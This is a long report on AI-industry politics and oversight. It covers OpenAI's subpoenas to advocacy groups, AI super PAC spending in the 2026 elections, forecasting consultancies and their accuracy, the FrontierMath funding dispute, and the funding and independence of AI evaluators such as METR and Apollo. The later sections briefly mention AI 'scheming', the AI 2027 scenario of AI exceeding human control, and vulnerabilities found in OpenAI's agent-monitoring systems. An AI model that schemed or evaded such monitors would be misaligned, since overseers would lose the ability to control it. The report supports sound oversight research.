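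Musk had sued OpenAI to block the change. OpenAI's lawyers asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk. According to Calvin, they also asked for his communications with Californian lawmakers and former OpenAI employees about SB 53. The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, had to answer a nearly identical demand that covered its contacts with journalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Calvin thinks the company used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

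OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this. He said that Encode had entered the dispute by siding with Musk, that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest, and that using a sheriff was standard practice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, one of the company's lawyers, said the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them and whether their backers owned stakes in OpenAI's rivals. Some of the evidence for secret backing was weak. OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the chair of one group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, but its owners had named it after the street's former name.

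OpenAI had some reason to ask about funders, because Encode had taken money from FLI, and FLI had once taken money from Musk. But Musk's gifts came years earlier and were far smaller than Buterin's, so they are poor evidence that Musk was directing Encode. Encode and the Midas Project both say they never received money from Musk, and nothing public has since contradicted them. An interest in funders also doesn't explain why OpenAI needed to see what Encode had told legislators about a state bill.

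A group that receives such a subpoena could run up large legal bills whether it searches its records or fights the demand, the law professor James Grimmelmann says in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. He adds that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, says in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers refused to cover the group because of news about the case. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

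The outcome was inconclusive. Johnston's lawyers advised him that he did not have to hand over everything OpenAI wanted. In late August a magistrate judge had stopped OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more evidence on Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had tried to intimidate anyone. By the end of October, Encode's bill, SB 53, had become law despite the subpoenas. OpenAI had also completed the restructuring the groups opposed, after reaching terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

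### Who paid for the election networks

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, launched in the same month as the Encode subpoenas. It wants light regulation and a single national standard instead of separate state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Including the firm's own gifts, these donors had given the network $125 million by November 2026. OpenAI itself is not one of the donors, but its head of global affairs helped found the network.

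Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to one of Public First's super PACs.

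Each network has one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced the money through federal filings. Leading the Future passed $20 million each to Think Big, for Democrats, and American Mission, for Republicans. Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, for Republicans, and $1 million to a super PAC that works with both parties. Public First's filings show less about where its money came from originally, because they often name Public First Action itself as the donor. Leading the Future has its own nonprofit, Build American AI, which pays for policy advertisements and does not have to disclose its donors (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

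Anthropic (2026) says that its $40 million may pay only for public education and policy work and not for influencing any election. The figures are consistent with this, since by June Public First Action had raised about $60 million from other donors, far more than the $24.3 million it is known to have passed to its super PACs. But the gift could still increase election spending indirectly. If Anthropic pays for education that other donors would otherwise have had to cover, those donors' money becomes available for elections.

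Anthropic also has an ordinary political action committee, which may give directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily, and federal law limits each of them to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). That limit explains why the company's two gifts, which were larger, went elsewhere.

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, regards both networks as part of the same problem. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that a tiny group is choosing the people who will regulate it. The networks want different laws, and Anthropic is asking for government powers that would apply to Anthropic itself. The objection still applies, because a company can benefit from designing the rules it must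 follow, even strict ones. Leading the Future's supporters make a similar charge, that regulation protects the companies already ahead.

### The Bores race

By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, in which the parties choose their candidates. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that $21.3 million of this concerned Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had shown in 2024 how to punish a few opponents heavily so that others would stay quiet.

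Bores lost in June, despite having more money spent for him than against him. By Sataua's figures, which are slightly higher than Sledge's, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing him. Leading the Future had removed a critic, but it is doubtful whether this counts as a win, because the nominee, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed what he called "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

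It also provoked its opponents into donating. The investor Jacob Eliosoff told Axios that he began giving because he feared a rich and ruthless network would frighten politicians into silence (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Curi reports that AI-safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4).

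Leading the Future answered that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so people serious about safety should build a broad coalition. It had supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. But its own coalition was shrinking. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected, and the network reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

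### What the money bought in November

Leading the Future became cautious after the primaries. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Supporting candidates who are almost certain to win earns some goodwill and a high success rate. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes cryptocurrency donors doing the same. A network's win rate is therefore a poor measure of its influence, and its results in closer races are more informative.

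| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
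| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

The sums come from Sataua and White, whose figures sometimes differ. For example, White puts the spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Trackers also differ on which groups to count, and totals for all AI super PACs over the whole election cycle range from $72 million to $79 million.

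In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) concludes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. That is true only if Florida's 25th district, which Moskowitz won by five points, doesn't count as competitive. Gage reports that Public First's Democrats won, while most of its Republicans lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, another new group, had the best record on paper, because all 11 of their targets lost.

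Party explains most of these results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Among the candidates Gage and Sataua list for the two networks, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever side of the AI argument had backed them. The most direct test was Florida's 25th district, where the networks opposed each other. Public First spent over three times as much as Leading the Future there, but the Republican it supported lost.

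Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI, so the advertisements are unlikely to have turned these races into votes on the subject. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also changed their tone on Trump to suit their audience.

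In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and local voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, used Graham's industry support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". This suggests that AI money can hurt the candidate it is meant to help, although a Democrat might have won in such a year without that attack.

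In one exception to a strong national swing towards Democrats, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance had opposed, lost his seat. Some in his party had warned the group that attacking Democrats might help elect people less willing to regulate AI. A single defeat does not show that Guardrails caused it, and the group's supporters would need more cases like it to prove that their money changes who wins.

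## How do forecasting consultancies earn their money, and how good are their forecasts?

Forecasting consultancies earn their money from client fees. Their clients are mostly companies and public agencies that must decide now about something years away. By the time a forecast proves right or wrong, the client has usually made the decision, and the people who bought the advice may have changed jobs. A renewed contract, like a renewed grant, is therefore weak evidence that the advice was accurate.

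### What clients buy

Subscriptions provide the steadiest income. They give clients a year's access to a research library and usually to the analysts who write for it. In a multi-client study, a firm researches one question and several sponsors share the cost and the results. A commissioned scenario study has one buyer, who can keep it private. Firms also run workshops, in which executives spend a day or two discussing how their industry might change. Market-research publishers sell single reports, often for several thousand dollars, and give the headline number to the press to advertise them.

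Consultancies also earn money from technology sellers, whose products they may be rating. The sellers subscribe to learn what buyers want, rent stands at conferences and pay to reprint reports that praise them.

Gartner, founded in 1979, is the largest forecasting consultancy. According to Morningstar's analysis, it has more than 2,400 experts and 13,000 customers. Its revenue in 2025 was $6.5 billion (Gartner, 2026), so on an average day it took in more than GovAI spent that whole year. The figures below combine second-quarter results from Gartner (2026) with third-quarter figures from Griffin (2026).

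| Line of business | What clients pay for | Revenue, April–June 2026 | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Left after direct costs, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | Research subscriptions, access to analysts | $1,290 million | $1,290 million | 77.5% |
| Conferences | Tickets and exhibition stands | $244 million | $86 million | 59.5% |
| Consulting | Projects for single clients | $142 million | $126 million | 37.9% |

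The last column shows why Gartner prefers subscriptions to consulting. A report costs the same to write whether it has one reader or ten thousand, while each consulting project needs its own staff.

Technology sellers accounted for a little under a quarter of Gartner's contract value, the annual value of its subscriptions, according to its annual report for 2024. If that share still holds, these sellers pay Gartner roughly $1.2 billion a year. Until February 2026, Gartner also owned Digital Markets, a group of websites where buyers compared software and sellers paid to be introduced to those buyers.

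Gartner's best-known rating is the Magic Quadrant, a chart that places sellers in one of four boxes according to their "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Gartner denies that payments affect a seller's position, but NetScout, a network software maker, sued it in 2014, alleging that they did. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020 because the ratings were opinions, which the constitution protects. The ruling protects honest critics, but it also makes lawsuits unlikely to reveal how a rating came about. A better test would compare what similar sellers pay with where they rank, but Gartner does not publish what each one pays.

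### AI as a subject and a rival

Clients ask Gartner about AI more than almost anything else. In its annual report for 2025, Gartner says it has moved staff to AI and uses a neural network to choose topics from clients' searches and questions. This probably makes the research more useful to subscribers, but it also directs analysts towards what clients already worry about, much as a donor's interests can direct a think tank.

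Clients who can ask a chatbot to compare software may question whether they need a Gartner subscription. Gartner lists keeping pace with AI among its business risks, and has built its own chatbot, AskGartner, which answers only from Gartner's research. Investors are nervous, and the shares fell about 13% on 3 November 2026, although the company had beaten revenue expectations and raised its forecast for the year (Holloway, 2026, *Gartner Q3 2026 earnings beat fails to stop 13% share slide*).

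Gartner's sales figures don't show that AI is taking its customers. Contract value grew by 3% in the year to September 2025, or 6% excluding the US federal government, which was cutting contracts (Gartner, 2025). By December, growth had fallen to 1% overall and 4% excluding the federal government, according to MarketBeat. Government cuts explain much of the slow growth, but growth among other clients was also falling. Total growth recovered only to 2.5% by September 2026. Chatbots and ordinary cost-cutting could each be responsible for some of the weakness.

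Gartner's public predictions about AI are hard to test. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the workers they had replaced with AI, unless they overhauled their workforce planning. Nobody counts the workers replaced by AI, and if the rehiring never happens, Gartner can say that employers improved their planning.

In a forecast about data centres from the same month, Gartner (2026) estimated that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030 if companies kept spending at their current pace. If lenders take the warning seriously and spending slows, the forecast will have been useful even if the losses never occur.

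### Forecasts that help to make their market

Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied this kind of influence at Gartner. They call such firms "promissory organisations", meaning intermediaries that constantly produce claims about the future and thereby help to shape the markets they describe. Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would keep improving at a steady exponential rate, is the familiar example of a forecast that helped to make itself true, because chip makers believed it and invested accordingly. Pollock and Williams object to treating every forecast like Moore's law, because some have lasting effects and others have almost none. They distinguish three kinds of work.

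Classification has the most lasting effect. The researchers spent almost a year observing an English council, which they call Melchester, as it chose software for managing its dealings with residents. The council asked Gartner about the supplier it preferred, a two-year-old company. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised against it. The company replied that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed and told the council not to read too much into its obscurity, but the council still dropped it.

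Rankings such as the Magic Quadrant have a strong effect, though suppliers dispute them. Analysts gather much of their evidence through conversations. At one conference, researchers watched an analyst discuss a supplier's failings with one of its customers, who defended the supplier. Another analyst said up to 17 colleagues might review a controversial report, but suppliers still complained of bias and blamed particular individuals.

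Getting a loosely worded prediction wrong can do a forecaster little harm. At a conference, a Gartner analyst reviewed his old forecasts in front of more than 200 people. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few in the audience thought this had happened even ten years later. When he asked how many of their campuses had courses taught partly online, a few more hands went up. The audience laughed at the mistakes, which did no obvious harm to his standing.

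The Melchester case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because some of the council's staff already doubted the supplier and may have used Gartner's rating to argue against it. The researchers also found their cases partly by luck, so their work can't show how often a rating decides a purchase. It does explain why a seller's later success is a poor test of its ranking. If a high ranking brings in customers, the seller will do well partly because of the ranking itself.

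Beckert (2021) extends the argument to organisations in general, which use "imagined futures" to guide their own decisions and to influence investors, regulators and employees. On this view, a company may buy a forecast more to persuade others of its plans than to learn what will happen. For example, an AI start-up can use a forecast that its market will be worth $400 billion to persuade investors, whether or not the forecast is right.

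### Scenario firms

Scenario planners describe several possible futures instead of predicting one. In the usual method, a client names a decision, such as whether to build a factory. The consultants list the forces that could affect it and pick two that are important and uncertain, such as how fast AI improves and how strictly governments regulate it. Combining the extremes of each gives four possible futures. The consultants write a story about each one, and the client asks which plans would work in all four and what early signs would show which future was developing.

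Nobody can score scenarios as they would a prediction. The stories contradict each other, so at least three must be wrong, and planners usually decline to say how likely each is. What actually happens tends to resemble parts of several of them. Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a story depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the whole story has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). A fair test would compare the decisions of companies that used scenarios with those of similar companies that did not. That is hard to arrange, since well-run companies may be more likely to hire scenario planners.

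Delphi surveys, which RAND developed in the 1950s, produce answers that can be checked. A panel of experts anonymously answers the same questions, such as what year a technology will become common. The organiser sends back a summary, typically the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and asks those outside the range to explain their answers. Everyone then answers again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from dominating, but the answers may still converge because people dislike disagreeing with the group.

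Olaf Helmer, who co-invented the Delphi method, helped found the Institute for the Future in 1968. The California nonprofit sells memberships to companies and public bodies, which get workshops and forecasts that usually look about ten years ahead. It also sells training and commissioned projects, and can accept grants.

Global Business Network began in California in 1987. Its founders included Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at the oil company Shell, and Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Companies paid for membership, which gave them access to its scenarios and to a network of scientists, writers and artists. The consultancy Monitor bought the firm around 2000 and went bankrupt in 2012. Deloitte then bought Monitor, and Global Business Network soon stopped operating under its own name. The Institute for the Future has no shareholders who could sell it, which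 may have helped it to last, though two organisations are too few to show this.

Schwartz's best-known scenario shows why scenarios are hard to score. In 1997 he and Peter Leyden published "The Long Boom" in *Wired*, describing 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. An accompanying list gave ten things that could spoil this future, including tension between the US and China, a rise in terrorism and a new plague. Several of them happened. A reader could fairly cite the main story as a failed forecast or the list as a successful one.

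Future Today Strategy Group, which the futurist Amy Webb founded in 2006 under another name, sells strategy advice and scenario work to large organisations. It has advertised itself with a free annual report on technology trends, which ran to about 1,000 pages in 2025. The report is useful for noticing unfamiliar subjects but little help in judging the firm's foresight, because a list that long would probably include whatever became important next.

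### Four sizes for one market

Forecasts of market size look easier to check because they give a number and a year. The market-research publishers Tractica, Grand View Research and MarketsandMarkets each forecast the size of the worldwide AI market in 2025.

| Publisher | Published | Forecast for 2025 | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractica | 2016 | $36.8 billion | Revenue from AI software |
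| Grand View Research | 2017 | $35.9 billion | Hardware, software and services |
| MarketsandMarkets | 2018 | $190.6 billion | Hardware, software and services |
| Grand View Research | 2019 | $390.9 billion | Hardware, software and services |

Grand View Research's second forecast was about 11 times its first, for the same year and under the same broad description. AI sales did not grow elevenfold between the two forecasts, so the firm had probably changed what it counted or how. The Tractica and Grand View Research figures in the first two rows are similar, but one covers software alone and the other covers the whole market, so the two firms disagreed about the market's size.

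No government statistic records how much was actually spent on AI. In September 2025 Gartner estimated that worldwide AI spending that year would reach nearly $1.5 trillion. Its total included $298 billion for smartphones that can run generative AI, $268 billion for servers designed for AI and about $298 billion for software, but only $14 billion for generative AI models. If only models count, all four forecasts look too high. If software is the right comparison, Tractica's figure was about eight times too low, and against Gartner's full total every forecast was far too low. That total is generous, however, because it includes the whole price of each phone, even the screen and camera.

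Nvidia's accounts provide a firmer check on these forecasts. Between February and October 2025, the chip designer sold about $131 billion of data-centre products, most of them for AI. Those nine months of sales were more than three times what Grand View Research had first forecast for the entire AI market in a full year. MarketsandMarkets was closer, but Nvidia's sales alone were more than two-thirds of its figure, so its forecast was almost certainly too low as well. The publishers were right that AI would grow fast, but a company that used their numbers to decide how much to invest would have been badly misled.

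A clear definition makes a forecast easier to check, but not more accurate. In 2011 Gartner predicted that Microsoft's Windows Phone would have 19.5% of the smartphone market in 2015, second to Android. According to Gartner's own later counts, Windows Phone's share that year was below 3%.

### Does the hype cycle exist?

Gartner's best-known theory of technology is the hype cycle, which it introduced in 1995. A new technology attracts attention and rises to a "peak of inflated expectations". It then disappoints people and falls into a "trough of disillusionment", before climbing more slowly to a plateau as they learn what it is good for. Each year Gartner publishes charts placing dozens of technologies on this curve, with its estimates of how long each will take to reach the plateau.

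Pollock and Williams cite critics who call the curve too general and a "folk theory", widely accepted without systematic research. They think some of this criticism is fair, but they did not test the curve. In a 2016 review, Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's records of where it had placed technologies over the years. They found inconsistencies and suggested that researchers keep the idea of hype but not necessarily the cycle.

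The investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies in the emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. Over 50 appeared in only one year. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve roughly as expected. In 2024 the *Economist* did a broader analysis and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

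A common weakness of these studies is that Gartner's analysts decide where to place each technology and drop many that no longer interest their clients. A technology that leaves the chart may have failed, changed its name or become too ordinary to mention. Even so, the evidence that disappointment often follows excitement is much better than the evidence that recovery comes next. A company that keeps a disappointing technology because the curve shows a recovery is relying on the part with the weakest evidence.

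### Forecasts that anyone can score

Some forecasters state a probability for a clearly defined event and publish it before the outcome is known. The usual way to grade them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

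Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and a 20% chance that a company will release a product by June. If both happen, the forecasts score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The average is 0.365, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% both times. Two questions are too few to judge anyone, but an average over a hundred is informative.

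Forecasters also get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. A consultant trying to impress a client has an incentive to exaggerate, since confidence tends to sell. Some researchers use an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so results from different projects are not always comparable.

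| Group | What it is | Who pays | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Inc | Company | Clients | Results of public tournaments; much client work is private |
| Metaculus | Public benefit corporation | Grants and sponsors | Forecasts and scores on its public questions |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Charity | Grants | Published probabilities and later scores |
| AI Futures Project | Charity | Donations and grants | Dated forecasts, which its staff grade |
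| Epoch AI | Charity | Grants and commissioned work | Open data and methods |

Good Judgment sells the forecasts of people it calls "superforecasters". The company grew out of a tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events and named the best 2% or so superforecasters. Their team beat its rivals by a wide margin, and many superforecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next, so their success was not all luck.

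The evidence is much weaker for the more dramatic claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and thought the gap might come from differences in how the organisers combined each group's forecasts.

Skill at forecasting elections and wars was not much help in forecasting AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks and some shorter-term events. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached it in July 2025. Across that question and three others on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average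 probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

Four questions about one fast-moving field are too few to rank the two groups in general. The results still matter for AI risk, because in the same project the typical superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, far below the 3% that AI experts gave. People who underestimated AI's progress may have underestimated its dangers too, although faster progress does not by itself make extinction likely. The institute published results that reflected badly on its own participants, whereas the Gartner analyst chose which old slides to show.

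Metaculus lets anyone forecast on its website, combines the forecasts and keeps a public record of how they turned out. Forecasts on its AI questions depend heavily on how the questions are worded. For example, a question about when "general AI" will arrive needs a list of tests that a machine must pass, so a forecaster may end up predicting which obscure test will take longest. The record is strongest for questions that resolve within a few years, and a good score on those is only indirect evidence about a forecast for 2050.

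The AI Futures Project tried to write a scenario that could be checked against events. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and soon exceed human control. Unlike most scenario planners, the group attached numbers and dates to many of the steps. In early 2026 it compared these with events and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario described. The group was assessing its own forecasts, and the most important steps come later in the scenario. But readers can repeat the comparison, which they couldn't do if the scenario had no dates.

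### Epoch AI and the mathematics test

Epoch AI mostly publishes data rather than predictions. It records how much computing power companies use to train their models, what the training costs and how well the models perform, and it lets others download the data. Anyone who doubts one of its projections can use the same data to make their own.

Epoch also builds tests, and one of them caused its most serious dispute. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which the best models then scored below 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored a little over 25%. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the test. A contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised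 and said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing it earlier (Fortune, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of Epoch's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing as a separate check. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but could tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It accepted that it should have done so consistently, and promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and access to data from the start.

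OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. One of its researchers said the company had not used them to guide o3's development, and nothing public contradicts this. Owning the problems could still have given OpenAI an advantage, because seeing them could help it decide what to work on and its competitors had no such access. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the withheld problems (The Decoder).

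Even a clean check on 50 problems gives only a rough estimate. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance could easily move its score by 12 percentage points in either direction. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it on a larger set of problems and measured about 10%. OpenAI's figure may still have been accurate, because the released model differed from the one it had demonstrated, and the two tests used different problems and amounts of computing power. The difference in results shows why buyers and journalists wanted a score from someone other than the seller.

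Epoch said it had approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* has since announced a $68 million renewal of its support for Epoch over three years. That is about $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. It could now build its next test without selling the questions to a company whose models will be tested on them. OpenAI still owns the original 300 problems under the contract.

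## What happens when a research charity works for AI companies or becomes a company?

Grants can let an organisation that builds AI tests, such as Epoch AI, work without AI companies' money, but an organisation that wants to examine an unreleased model can get access only from the company that built it.

METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all do this kind of work. METR, in Berkeley, studies whether AI companies could lose control of their systems. Apollo, which began in London in 2023, looks for "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Redwood works on ways to stop an untrustworthy AI from doing damage.

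### What evaluators need from a company

Outside testers usually get access to a model late and only briefly. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5, no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model miss some of the worst risks, because a model can cause trouble inside the company long before its release. Evaluators therefore want to work inside the company, with access to training records, monitoring systems and staff. But this gives the company more to withhold from evaluators it dislikes.

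METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. METR doesn't give the tokens' value in its account of its funding, so outsiders can't tell how much they are worth.

Evaluators get private information from AI companies in return for accepting limits on what they may say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of anything non-public. They may say that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests, but outside official statements they should not say that no company's model comes close to doing a certain task. The policy also warns them against confirming that they lack access to a model. An evaluator may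 therefore know more about a company than any other outsider but be less free than a journalist to discuss it.

### Who pays, who edits and who can end the work

METR refuses company money, while Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an established industry whose members are paid fairly. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on an evaluation's result, and beyond its fees it takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must not take part in evaluating it.

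These rules remove the most obvious temptation, but a company that dislikes one report can still hire someone else for the next. METR avoids this problem by relying on donors instead. Its first large grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). METR used to accept gifts from AI companies' employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. It now refuses any gift made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. The stricter rule is easier to follow now, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

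A company that doesn't pay for a report may still influence it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit reports to companies for approval. This time no company could veto the public report, but each could remove its own non-public information. METR mentioned these cuts only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

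A company could also leave before approving the use of its information, without METR telling the public. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and withdrew. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is. METR volunteered these details and called for clearer disclosure standards in future.

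The company's power to end evaluators' access probably matters most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is correct, and it applies to every voluntary arrangement. A bank that locks out its supervisor breaks the law, while an AI company that ends an evaluation mainly risks embarrassment. That embarrassment may be considerable if the company has already announced the evaluation, so publicity gives evaluators some protection.

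| | METR | Apollo Research | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit, independent since 2023 | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Nonprofit |
| Income | Donations and a small European Union contract | Contracts, investors and some philanthropy | Largely grants from Coefficient Giving |
| Company payments | Refuses money, accepts free tokens | Asks for market-rate fees; refuses other grants and investment from companies it evaluates | Unclear |
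| Publication | No company veto over its 2026 risk report, but companies could redact | Two public reports on its OpenAI pilot; OpenAI may request redactions | Unclear |

### Redwood, METR and the OpenAI investigation

OpenAI brought Redwood in during 2026, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Coefficient Giving was already funding Redwood and has recommended more than $70 million for it over two years, a total that may include the $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether OpenAI paid Redwood or could edit its findings, but Redwood had little need of a fee with that much grant money.

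METR investigated the same incident, and its critics worried more about personal ties than about fees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to judging these models.

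METR's policy is to judge a conflict of interest by whether a reasonable outsider who read its full details would trust the assessment materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies this test to the whole field. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between all of them. He asks how people would react if oil companies had a similar relationship with the groups that inspected them.

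His argument is mainly about whether the public can trust such evaluators, and he does not cite a finding that these ties changed. There is some evidence of independence. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. METR had earlier done the same at Anthropic. But a company can benefit from learning about flaws like these because it can fix them, so a recommendation against releasing a profitable model would test the relationship more.

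### The dismissals at OpenAI

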